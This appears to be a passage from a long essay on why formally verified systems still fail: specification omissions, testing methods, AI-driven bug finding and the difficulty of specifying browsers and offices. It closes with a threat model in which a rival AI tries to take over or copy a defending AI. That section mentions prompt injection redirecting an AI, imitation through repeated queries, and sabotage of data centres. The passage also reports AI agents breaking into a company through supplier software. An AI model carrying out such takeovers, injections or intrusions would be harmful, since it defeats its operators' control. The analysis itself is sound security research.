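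Fonseca and colleagues call all three systems research prototypes, so the systems' bug counts are weak evidence about commercial software. But even mature programs can have bugs outside the part that a specification covers. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but the programmers had to write a lot of code that it doesn't cover.

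### A compiler and a Wi-Fi standard

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including the verified C compiler CompCert, on randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues report that 11 of these were in CompCert.

Two of these came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a distance in memory, enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a distance of −44,432. The proof covered this instruction, but no PowerPC processor has it. The assembler, which turns instructions into bits, rejected it, so the mistake did no harm.

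A more serious omission affected WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks at the time. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this key stays secret and that nobody can forge the messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could still decrypt some of the traffic.

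The laptop starts using the key when it receives the third message. It encrypts each packet by XORing it with a string of bits computed from the key and a packet number, which must never repeat. If the laptop's reply, the fourth message, gets lost, the access point resends the third. Many devices then reinstalled the key and restarted the packet numbers. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

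If the laptop sends two packets with the same number, it XORs both with the same string. Anyone nearby can record the packets and XOR them together, which cancels the string, as in the attack on the recursive authentication protocol. An attacker who can guess one packet, perhaps because it is a standard message, can then recover the other with one more XOR. The attacker has not learned the key or forged a message, so the theorem still holds, but nobody had written down the requirement that a device install each key only once.

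### Verified cryptographic libraries in 2026

Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, develops the libcrux library, which Signal uses to protect against quantum computers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in code without proofs. One of them put the bytes of a number in the wrong order on some machines, which stopped some Signal messages from decrypting. Another let a counter overflow and start again, so the library reused a number that must never repeat, much as the Wi-Fi devices did.

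The other four are in the specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant, a missing step and a wrong definition of multiplication. The wrong definition made some proofs unsound. These proofs were about a version of the code for faster processor instructions, and they relied on axioms, which are statements that a checker accepts without proof. One false axiom can be enough to prove anything. If 2 × 3 = 5 were an axiom, then 5 would equal 6, because 2 × 3 is also 6. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 1, which makes all numbers equal, so one could "prove" that any program returns the right number.

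Cryspen replied on February 12, a week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper, with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The reply acknowledges one bug in an unverified wrapper and another in replacement code that the developer's tests had never run, meant for machines without certain instructions. It adds that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, now says that at least four of the bugs are in the verified code.

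The two sides also argued about how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and blocked its account. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Omissions often come to light only when outsiders look for them, and outsiders may stop looking if nobody welcomes their reports.

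*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also examines hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of its proofs. Kobeissi argues that some of the translation's 35 stages distort details that matter for security. A property proved for the translated program may then not hold for the program that people run.

Writing proofs can also reveal flaws in other people's code. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* reports that Cryspen's developers discovered a timing leak called KyberSlash while verifying their own version of a key-agreement method. Their checks forbid dividing secret numbers, because division can take longer for some numbers than for others. Other widely copied versions of the method divided secret numbers. Bhargavan, who wrote the report, also lists what the checks can't prevent, such as leaks that the compiler or processor introduces.

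Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how thoroughly they documented what they had proved, whether they reran the proofs automatically when the code changed, and how clearly they told users which parts had no proof.

The table sorts one failure from each project by the three ways in which a specification can fall short.

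| System | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | The specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice | Omitted property |
| WPA2 handshake | Devices installed the same key again and reused packet numbers | Omitted property |
| Verdi | Correct code ran out of memory | Omitted behaviour |
| CompCert | The model allowed an instruction that doesn't exist | Omitted behaviour |
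| Chapar | The network duplicated packets | False assumption |
| libcrux | Proofs relied on a wrong definition of multiplication | False assumption |

Some cases fit more than one row. The WPA2 proof also left key installation out of its model, so nobody could have stated the missing requirement without first extending the model. The bug in IronFleet's build tool fits no row, because it concerned whether there was a proof at all.

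### Breaking a program on purpose

Developers can look for omissions before attackers do. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a verified program and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, either the disabled piece was useless or the specification doesn't require what that piece did.

For the file server, removing the check on who owns a file would make the confidentiality proof fail, as it should. But the programmer might also have made the server send the same refusal whether or not a file exists, so that Bob couldn't learn the names of Alice's files. If that protection were removed, the proof would still pass, which would reveal that the specification leaves out file names.

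On IronFleet, the tool rediscovered the missing requirement about repeated requests. It needed an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third. The third took so many because IronFleet's proof compares a design with a program, and the tool had to make matching changes to both. This method works only if the program already does more than its specification requires. If the programmers had also forgotten about repeated requests, there would have been no code handling them for the tool to disable.

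Reintroducing old bugs is a more targeted version of the same idea. For their proofs about Signal's encryption, Chaudhuri and colleagues put two bugs that developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the AI agents produced a machine-checked proof that this copy was insecure. A failed proof of security would have been weaker evidence, because the agents might just have been unable to find a proof. The results show that the specification rules out those two bugs, but bugs that people have already fixed may not resemble the ones they have missed.

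Another test is to prove something absurd from the specification alone. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter. They proved that after a client asks the counter to add one, the counter could hold any value, because the specification doesn't limit how often a single request takes effect. A reader who had overlooked the missing limit in the original specification would probably notice that this result is wrong.

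Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification should write such tests. These people could also write a second specification from the same informal description, and someone could then try to prove that the two allow the same traces. If one specification requires each request to take effect exactly once and the other requires at least once, the proof fails on a trace in which a request takes effect twice, and the writers have to decide which they meant. But if neither writer thinks of memory or timing, the two specifications may match even though both leave them out.

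Verification tools need tests as well. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe how they tested Alive2, which checks whether a compiler changed a program's meaning while trying to make it faster. Compilers rarely make this mistake, so there are few examples on which Alive2 should raise an alarm. They therefore generated random programs, changed each one slightly, ran both versions, and kept the pairs that gave different results. If Alive2 accepts such a change as correct, it has a bug. A similar test would have exposed the bug in IronFleet's build tool, which approved every program whenever the prover crashed.

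### Comparing the model with the real system

These tests can reveal a missing requirement, but they are less useful for checking whether the model matches the machine. That requires running both and comparing the results, as Busi and colleagues did for the Sancus processor. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using formal models as references for fuzzing, with the same random inputs fed to the model and the real program. To test a mathematical definition of a programming language, for example, one could generate random programs, work out from the definition what each should do, and run them on the real software. Any difference between the expected and actual results means there is an error in the definition or the software.

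Fonseca and colleagues tested the shim layers in this way. Their software duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts writes to the disk and makes requests to the operating system fail, as sometimes happens in real networks and computers. Together with tests written for particular assumptions, it detected every shim-layer bug except the one in which Verdi ran out of memory. With further tests of the specifications and tools, they could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But they built the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might do worse on a new system.

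Random tests also give weak protection against an attacker. If the model and the real system agree on a million random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. But if the real system has a back door that opens when somebody enters one particular 64-bit number, a million random tests have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding it, while an attacker who reads the code may find it immediately.

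### Searching for rules that nobody wrote down

Random tests work best when failures are obvious, such as when a program crashes or disagrees with a formal model. Many programs have no formal model, and they can break a rule without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these failures logic bugs and describes the rules as implicit. For example, a tool that looks for crashes would miss a database returning the wrong row, but an AI model might be able to work out the rule from the code.

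In *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a test on 21 bugs that people had found in four open-source projects between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, and the rest were in software for images and data compression. The researchers gave the AI model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had to find an input for which the old and repaired versions behaved differently, and it could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. Sometimes the researchers also told it which rule the code broke.

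They compared four methods. In code review, an AI agent reads the program and tests whether suspected flaws are real. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code follows its rules, and looks for the step where the argument fails. The other two methods combine the model with existing tools, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to each part of the program.

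| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found the 13 bugs in the third row by reading the code, and the symbolic execution tool itself confirmed only two.

For the two best methods, most of the difficulty was in finding the rule. Once the model had the rule, it could nearly always find the violation. This fits the record of verified systems, where "each device installs a key only once" was easy to disprove once Vanhoef and Piessens thought to check it.

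Newer models are better at working out the rules for themselves. With code review and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) notes that the newer models remember some of the old bugs from their training, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also assumed that a model had understood the rule if it submitted a successful input, although with 1,000 attempts it might sometimes have succeeded by luck.

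Memory can't explain the new bugs. Beyond the 21 in the test, the models found 316 others in old versions of the software, of which developers already knew about or had fixed 189. The researchers are reporting the remaining 127. They also found flaws in software whose main purpose is to enforce security rules:

- Linux lets people load small programs into the kernel after a component called the eBPF verifier has checked that they are safe. Informal proofs revealed more than a hundred ways in which it could be wrong. In one, which dates from 2020, it took a memory address that could not be zero and assumed that the last 32 bits of the address could not all be zero either. An attacker could use this to gain more control over the machine.
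- The compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, accepted a program that used memory after giving it up. The models found several dozen violations of the language's rules.
- Caliptra, an open design for a security chip, checked its built-in software before loading it, but an attacker could swap the software between the check and the loading.
- On macOS, any local user could change who owned system files and take full control of the computer. Antipov notes that Apple's new hardware protection for memory does not stop this kind of attack, because it involves no memory error.

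Despite its name, the eBPF verifier is an ordinary program that has not itself been proved correct. But the rule about addresses is the kind of statement that could appear as a condition in a proof, and it would have looked harmless there.

AI can also turn the rules it infers into tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that does this, and it found bugs in widely used Python packages such as NumPy and Pandas (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). They had to check the results by hand because an inferred rule is only a guess about what the programmers intended. If an AI had reported that IronFleet's specification allows a repeated request to take effect twice, IronFleet's developers could have replied, as they did to Fonseca and colleagues, that they had never promised to prevent this.

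### Can anyone know that nothing is missing?

A specification may still have omissions after a team has tried all of these methods and found none. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that observations can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. One successful attack is enough to show that it is insecure, but however many attacks fail, the next may succeed.

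Herley concluded that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting "a secure password must contain a symbol" would require finding a secure password without a symbol, but nobody can observe that a password is secure. Likewise, no observation can disprove a claim that every secure network must meet a certain requirement. Lists of requirements therefore tend to grow, whether or not the additions help.

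A single attack can refute the claim that a specification leaves out nothing an attacker can use, but no observation can confirm it. An attack would also confirm the opposite claim, that the specification leaves something out, but 50 years without one would not refute it, because a pessimist could still say that nobody has found the gap. The fact that observation can't refute the pessimist's claim is no reason to believe it.

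Böhme goes further, arguing that we must generally assume any sufficiently large software system has flaws that attackers can exploit. He lists nine reasons why guarantees fail. Two concern the choice of properties, four concern the reasoning about them, and three concern people. For example, every proof depends on tools that somebody else has to trust. Another of his examples is a picture-cropping tool introduced on Google's phones in 2018. Researchers discovered in 2023 that the part people had cropped out, which might show a credit card number, could still be in the file. Apparently nobody had made it a requirement that cropping a picture should delete the rest of it, though this seems obvious today.

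Böhme says that every security method will miss something, and he proposes learning from each new attack. For the Wi-Fi attack, that would mean fixing the devices, adding to the specification the requirement that they install each key only once, and then checking whether proofs about other protocols had left out the same requirement.

This is good advice, but the argument about nets is weaker than it sounds. Böhme's examples show that people have often overlooked requirements in large systems, which gives us strong reason to expect more omissions in systems of that kind. But he lists only cases in which somebody found a flaw, so specifications with nothing missing would never appear among them. His nine reasons explain how a guarantee can fail, but they don't prove that every guarantee must.

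One reply to Böhme is that the assumptions behind a proof can be written down and checked one by one. The evidence partly supports this. Fonseca and colleagues found that all 16 bugs involved a small part of what the proofs relied on, typically a few hundred lines where verified code meets something else. Chapar's assumption about the network was false, but anyone who had read it could have tested it by sending a packet twice. Developers can sometimes replace an assumption with a proof, as the verified lightbulb's developers did for its compiler and processor.

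Nobody can check an assumption that hasn't been listed, and a proof checker finds only some of the missing ones. It rejects a proof that needs a condition the theorem doesn't state, so every logical condition must be stated. But the theorem doesn't include the assumption that the model matches the real machine, so the checker accepts the proof whether or not the machine can run out of memory. Böhme quotes Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who conclude that there is "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real system invulnerable to all attacks.

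Even without a proof, people can have good evidence. Suppose that before any search, there is a 50% chance that a specification has exactly one omission that an attacker could use, and otherwise it has none. An AI model then searches for it and would find it 71% of the time, which is how often Mythos 5.2 found the bugs in the test. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is an omission falls to

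(0.5 × 0.29) / (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5) ≈ 22%.

A second unsuccessful search, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the estimate to about 8%. In practice, searches by similar models are not independent, because they may overlook the same things. And the 71% comes from bugs that people had already found. For a kind of attack that no person or AI has thought of, such as Spectre before 2018, the figure could be close to zero, and finding nothing would hardly change the estimate.

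Nobody can prove that a specification of a real system is complete, but that doesn't mean it has an omission an attacker could use. For a device as simple as the garage-door opener, a specification that also covered timing and the network card might well leave nothing an attacker could use over the network, though the owner could never be sure. A large office network has many thousands of places where verified code would meet something else, and judging by the record so far, its specification would very likely have at least one omission.

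## Can browsers, offices and cloud services be specified at all?

The largest proofs so far concern kernels, encryption and small libraries, whose developers can say fairly exactly what the software is for. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, argues that such software is a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Dodds, who has spent years helping Galois's clients work out what their systems should do, claims that most software has no formal specification and that there is reason to believe nobody could write a precise and coherent one.

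### A compiler and a web browser

Dodds imagines that humanity has one year to produce a verified version of GCC, the widely used C compiler. This would take warehouses full of mathematicians, but Dodds bets it would cost less than $2.4 billion, because people have verified a compiler before and know what the proof has to establish. The mathematicians couldn't start on a verified web browser, because nobody can say formally what a browser is. Dodds hypothesizes that verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive" once a good specification exists.

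The essay lists five features that the most useful specifications tend to have. The table applies them to a compiler and a browser.

| Feature | Compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | The compiled program may do only what the original program may do | The browser lays out pages, plays video, stores passwords and runs strangers' programs |
| Easy to reason about | Programmers can predict the compiled program's results from the original | The behaviour of one page can depend on many standards at once |
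| Encapsulated, with a clear boundary between inside and outside | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | Data moves between websites, extensions, files, the camera and the user |
| Broadly agreed upon | Programmers mostly accept a published definition of the language | Users expect even faulty pages to display somehow |
| Stable under change | A language standard can last for years | Browser makers add features every few weeks |

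Dodds adds that compilers and kernels fit this list only because researchers spent half a century inventing ways to specify them, so other kinds of software may fit it later.

Browsers lack a specification that rules out some behavior and that their makers and users would accept. They do have specifications in a literal sense, because one can always declare the set of traces that Chrome can produce to be its specification. That specification is precise, and Chrome satisfies it. But it permits every bug in Chrome, including the ones attackers can use, so a proof that Chrome meets it would be worthless.

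There are many informal specifications, but they don't match each other. Clients have given Dodds anything from two slides to a 7,000-page document. When the software doesn't match the specification, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When Dodds asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often haven't thought about it, although an attacker will look for exactly those situations.

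### Documents that different programs read differently

Poll (2018), in *Formal Methods for Security?*, blames the overwhelming majority of security bugs on code that handles input, such as a PDF or a picture, rather than on security features such as password checks. The formats are too complicated, their specifications are long prose documents, and programmers hand-write the code that interprets them. Formats also nest, so an email may contain a PDF that contains a picture, and a mistake in the code for any of these formats may let an attacker in.

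Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor captured what people think they should do. PDF should be one of the easier formats to specify, since it has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. According to Dodds, one reason for the difficulty is that users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents, each slightly differently. In a large collection, most documents were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

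Differences in how programs display the same file can matter for security even if no program crashes. Suppose an invoice shows €1,000 in the reader a manager uses to approve it and €10,000 in the reader the accounts department uses to pay it. Each reader may be working as its makers intended, but the company loses €9,000.

For *The reckless, infinite scope of web browsers*, DeVault (2020) counted the words in all 1,217 specifications that the web's main standards body had published, and found 114 million. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take over two and a half years of eight-hour days. Browsers need to implement only part of this material, though a substantial part.

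However, a long standard can still be precise. Andreas Kling, who is building a new browser called Ladybird, finds that the main standards for web pages now consist mostly of algorithms that programmers can follow with much less guesswork than in the past. Willison (2023) quotes him as a tribute to the standards' writers' twenty years of work. Researchers have also formalized some parts of the web, including the core of the DOM, the tree-shaped structure in which a browser stores a page, in a 2018 definition listed by the University of Exeter's Software Assurance & Security Research Team (2019). So Dodds's argument is stronger for PDF, where several years of work failed, than for the web, where the standards have become more precise. But even if the definition of how to display a page were complete, a browser that followed it would display a fake bank's page as faithfully as a real one's.

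### Could AI write the missing specifications?

AI agents can now write specifications of existing software. *Specula* (2026) describes agents that do this for system software and then search for errors without human help, and concludes that the method can be reliable even though the agents often aren't. One way to check such a specification is to compare it with traces recorded from the running system, as Dubray (2026) does in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*

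This comparison can reveal that a specification misdescribes the software, but not that the software does the wrong thing. If an AI specified a PDF reader this way and the specification matched every trace, it would include all of that reader's peculiar repairs, and perhaps the flaw that an attacker uses.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested how well AI agents work out what software should do. Without help, the agents fixed 85.0% of the reported problems they were given in real programs. They did no better when they wrote their own specification and proved their repair against it. When researchers gave them a correct specification, they fixed between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. A specification also shows which functions need changing, but that explains only about a third of the gain. The agents could evidently write the code and the proofs, but had more trouble deciding what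 to prove.

The researchers in that test had a correct answer, but people may not have agreed on one for a browser or an office. Dodds expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, and people to then quickly verify every compiler and small kernel. After that, Dodds expects progress to stall, because an AI can't tell people what they want a system to do.

### Permissions that change every day

In an office, security also depends on who has which account and what each account may do. A company with 2,000 employees and 50,000 shared folders has 100 million employee-folder pairs, and for each pair it either wants to allow access or doesn't. If the settings are wrong for one pair in a million, there are 100 errors.

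One can prove that a file server obeys its table of permissions whatever the table contains, so the proof stays valid when the table changes. But the company also needs the table to be right, and a correct table can suddenly become wrong. When Carol moves from payroll to sales, she should lose access to the salary files, but her move doesn't change the table, so she keeps access until somebody removes the permission. The same problem arises when a supplier's contract ends, or when an administrator leaves a password in a shared file during a repair.

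Formal tools can find some of these mistakes. Barthe cites a verified algorithm that detects conflicts between the rules of a firewall, which decides what traffic may enter a network. Its developers used it on policies with several hundred thousand rules. If one rule lets a supplier's computers reach the payroll server and another blocks all outside traffic to it, the algorithm can report the conflict, but the company has to decide which rule it wants. If the person who added the supplier's rule left years ago, perhaps nobody knows which to keep. The algorithm also can't detect a mistaken rule that no other rule contradicts.

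Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, describes specification as a loop in which people keep talking about what they want and only occasionally write part of it formally. For example, a customer sees the first version and then asks for it to survive a machine failure. If this is how organisations find out what they want, a formal specification records their wishes at one moment and needs constant revision.

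### An employee who shares a file with an intruder

Even if the permissions are right in the morning, an intruder can persuade somebody to change them. Suppose the file server with users such as Alice and Bob gets a third kind of request. In share(*u*, *f*, *v*), user *u* asks the server to let user *v* read file *f*, and the server agrees only if *u* is the owner. The confidentiality requirement becomes:

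In every trace, the server sends the contents of *f* to a user *v* only if *v* owns *f* or the owner has shared *f* with *v*.

The proof is almost the same as before, because the server checks this condition each time it sends a file. Now Mallory, an intruder, opens an account called "external-audit", emails Alice while posing as the company's auditor, and asks for the salary file. Alice believes the email. The trace is:

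1. share(Alice, salaries, external-audit)
2. read(external-audit, salaries)
3. The server sends the contents of the salary file to external-audit.

The server has obeyed its specification at every step, and Mallory has the salaries.

Suppose instead that the account really belonged to the company's auditor. The trace would be the same three events. Since a specification either allows or forbids a trace, this one can't stop Mallory without also stopping the auditor. A hyperproperty can't distinguish the two cases either, because it also depends only on the traces. The cases differ in who owned the account and whether Alice was right about the owner, and the model includes neither.

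Robust declassification, which stops attackers from gaining by interfering with a release, comes closer to describing what went wrong, since Mallory's email interfered with Alice's decision. But Alice routinely decides what to share based on emails, many of them from outsiders. If nothing an outsider wrote could influence what she released, she could never send a customer a document they had asked for.

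The company can make Mallory's task harder by adding rules to the model. It might require a second employee to approve any sharing with outsiders, and make outsiders' access expire after a week. One can prove that the server enforces both rules. Mallory then has to deceive two people, but would still have ample time to copy a file before the access expires.

Some kinds of deception have a technical solution. A security key is a small device that logs its owner in only at the web address where the owner registered it. If an employee uses it on a fake login page at another address, the intruder gets nothing that works on the real site, however convincing the page looks. This works because employees never need to log in to a fake page, whereas they do need to share files with outsiders.

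### Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, an intrusion at the AI company Anthropic showed how much security can depend on suppliers. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarizing a Washington Post story).

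Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). It also said they had earlier tried for several days to break into its own software directly and failed.

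Cathedral and Anthropic describe the intrusion differently. In a report quoted by Yildirim, Cathedral says such weaknesses in ordinary business software should be "a wake-up call for every company in America", while Anthropic says the researchers' access was limited. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Anthropic also runs a programme that pays outside researchers to report flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. But the companies agree that the agents got in through suppliers' software.

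A proof about all of Anthropic's own code would not have prevented this. Proofs about the suppliers' products might have, if the flaws were programming errors, but customers usually don't have the source code needed to produce them. A customer can instead state what it assumes about each supplier and limit what the supplier's software can reach. Any proof about the whole company would have included the assumption "our human resources software lets only authorized people in" in its trusted base, and that assumption would have been false.

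Suppliers may also hold a company's most sensitive assets. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Salesforce Ben, a trade website, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating reported access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of access beyond that environment.

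### Verifying a small core

One reply to Dodds is that security may not require a specification of the whole browser. In 2012 Dongseok Jang, Zachary Tatlock and Sorin Lerner built Quark, a browser with a structure similar to Chrome's. They didn't verify the large, complicated code that displays pages, but confined each tab so that it could reach anything outside itself only through a small verified program. Barthe calls this approach shim verification, after the thin layer of verified code in the middle. The proof shows, among other things, that tabs can't interfere with each other and that the address bar displays the right address.

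This specification has most of the features on Dodds's list. It concerns a clear boundary, and it doesn't change when someone invents a new way to display text. If a malicious picture lets an attacker take over a user's email tab, the attacker can't use that tab to interfere with the user's bank tab. The attacker can still read the email in the tab and send more in the user's name. Quark also relies on the operating system to confine the tabs, and on the user to notice when the address bar correctly shows the address of a fake bank.

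Aaron Bohannon instead tried to describe more of the browser. Barthe reports that Bohannon defined a model of the core of Firefox and proved a form of noninterference for programs that respond to a stream of events. The proof is about the model, which is far smaller than Firefox.

Cloud services can separate their customers with a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Barthe cites proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. Some of these proofs account for one processor core seeing another core's writes to memory in an unexpected order. As with the seL4 kernel, such proofs leave each customer responsible for everything inside their own compartment. A customer also starts and deletes virtual machines through an administrator's account, and an intruder who steals its password can delete all of that customer's machines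 even if the hypervisor works as specified.

According to Anthropic, this general kind of separation worked in October, since the researchers got into business systems but didn't reach the model weights. But an office can't keep everything valuable in a small core, because payroll staff need software that contains salaries, and employees discuss secrets in ordinary messages.

### Specifying only who may do what

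A company could also leave its applications unspecified and formalize just its access policy. Amazon developed Cedar, a language for writing such policies. One rule might permit members of the payroll group to read salary files, and another might forbid anyone to read them from a computer that the company doesn't manage. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. Barthe reports that Cutler and colleagues formalized key properties of the language in Lean.

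Properties like these hold for every possible set of rules, so they remain true when the rules change each day. Because each rule has an exact meaning, software can compare Monday's policy with Friday's and report whether anybody has gained access to the salary files. The company can also choose a lasting requirement, such as "nobody outside the payroll group may read salary files", and check every change against it. This is probably the best available way to handle changing permissions, because people only have to agree on a few requirements that rarely change.

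It still leaves a lot to trust. Amazon's working version of Cedar is written in Rust, and its developers compare it with the Lean version on large numbers of random inputs, which is strong evidence that the two agree but not a proof. Every application has to ask Cedar before it acts, and the login system has to identify the person making the request. Somebody also has to keep the payroll group's membership list up to date. If Carol is still on it after her move to sales, Cedar will follow the policy and let her read the salaries. If the policy lets owners share their files, Cedar will also let Alice share hers with Mallory.

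### Rebuilding systems so that people can specify them

If today's formats are too ambiguous to specify, people could replace them. Poll wants formats defined formally instead of in prose, with software that generates parsers directly from the definitions. During its work on PDF, Galois developed DaeDaLus, a language for describing formats.

Suppose a company accepted invoices only as four numbers: the supplier, the order, the amount and the date. The format's definition would fit on a page, every program would read an invoice the same way, and code generated from the definition would reject everything else. This would rule out the invoice that shows two different amounts, along with many of the input bugs that Poll describes. But all the company's suppliers would have to adopt the new format. If the company instead kept PDF and rejected every document that broke the standard, it would turn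 away many that open without trouble today.

Dodds doubts that building systems from a rigorous specification would be worthwhile in most cases. AI has reduced some of the work, since agents can write both the new program and its proof, but people would still have to give up features they rely on. To make its systems specifiable, an office may have to do without attachments in arbitrary formats, unrestricted file sharing, and the ability to connect a new supplier's software in an afternoon. Such restrictions might be acceptable in a bank's payment system, but probably not in most offices.

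Even then, the generated code would accept a fraudulent invoice with four plausible numbers. Catching the fraud would require checks like those in Clark and Wilson's model, which rely on employees to record deliveries honestly.

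## What would an AI defender have to formalize to keep a challenger out?

Offices have to share files with outsiders, connect new suppliers and open unfamiliar documents. An AI system that controlled its own machines could avoid most of this. Suppose such a system, the defender, runs ten data centres and does its own engineering. Later, another company or country builds a rival AI, the challenger, which may be more capable and tries to take over or copy the defender. The defender can write proofs far faster than people can, and it can rebuild its machines to make them easier to verify.

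A system can meet a formal specification for access control and still be easy to break into. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably safe systems* that it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Anyone who entered eight zeros had valid credentials, so a launch system with that code could have met the specification.

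### A candidate property

The defender might start by requiring that nothing from outside change its code, weights or keys except through an authorized update. To write this in symbols, let *P*(*t*) be the code, weights and keys after the first *t* events of a trace. For every trace and every *t*,

if *P*(*t* + 1) ≠ *P*(*t*), then event *t* + 1 is an update *u* with valid(*u*, *P*(*t*)), and *P*(*t* + 1) = apply(*u*, *P*(*t*)).

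Here apply(*u*, *P*) is the result of installing *u* correctly, and valid(*u*, *P*) defines which updates count as authorized. For example, an update might be valid if at least seven of the ten data centres have signed it, each with its own key.

This is a trace property, so refinement can't break it. Proving it would also rule out code injection without a list of attacks.

But this definition of "valid" is too weak. The challenger could record a buggy update and resend it years later. Its signatures would still be correct, so the defender would reinstall the bug. To prevent this, valid(*u*, *P*) also has to check that the version number is higher than the current one. It should also require a machine-checked proof that the new code enforces the same rule, since otherwise a single update could switch the protection off. And it has to restrict changes to the keys. If an update replaced all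 ten keys with the challenger's own, every later change the challenger made would satisfy the property, much as System Z obeyed the Bell–LaPadula rules once it had declassified everything.

Secrecy needs a second requirement, with the same form as delimited release. Suppose *M* and *M′* are two starting states that differ only in their weights and keys. Then

if release(*M*) = release(*M′*), then observed(*M*) = observed(*M′*),

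where release(*M*) is everything the defender may reveal and observed(*M*) is everything an outsider can see. If the defender answers questions from outside, its answers depend on its weights, so they have to count as permitted releases. A rival that asks enough questions can then train a model to imitate it without breaking the rule.

Both requirements can hold even while the challenger controls what the defender does. Attackers can sometimes make current AI systems follow instructions hidden in the text they read, which is called prompt injection. If the challenger sent the defender such a text, the defender might start working for the challenger even though its code, weights and keys had not changed.

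The two requirements also don't cover keeping the defender running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use preventive sabotage against a rival's bid for AI dominance, and describe a form of deterrence based on this threat. A state that cut the power to all ten data centres would stop the defender without changing or learning anything that the requirements protect.

### The defender's list

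Even if the defender added these missing requirements, a proof would show that the network meets them only if the model described everything they depend on. The table lists what the defender would have to state.

| Layer | What the defender has to state |
|---|---|
| Authority | Which keys can approve an update, how many must sign, and who or what controls each key |
| Permitted releases | Everything outsiders may learn, including from answers, message lengths and timing |
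| Interfaces | The response to every possible input at every connection, including malformed ones |
| Processors | What every chip does and may leak, including the chips inside disks and network cards |
| Manufacture and supply | Why each chip should match the design that the proof describes |
| Updates | What a new version must prove before installation, and what happens if installation stops halfway |
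| Repair | How a replacement machine joins the network, and how a discarded one loses its secrets |
| Human staff | What each person can reach, and how many would have to cooperate to do serious harm |
| Learned components | Which actions they can take, whatever they decide |
| Sensors | How wrong a reading can be, and how many sensors can be wrong at once |

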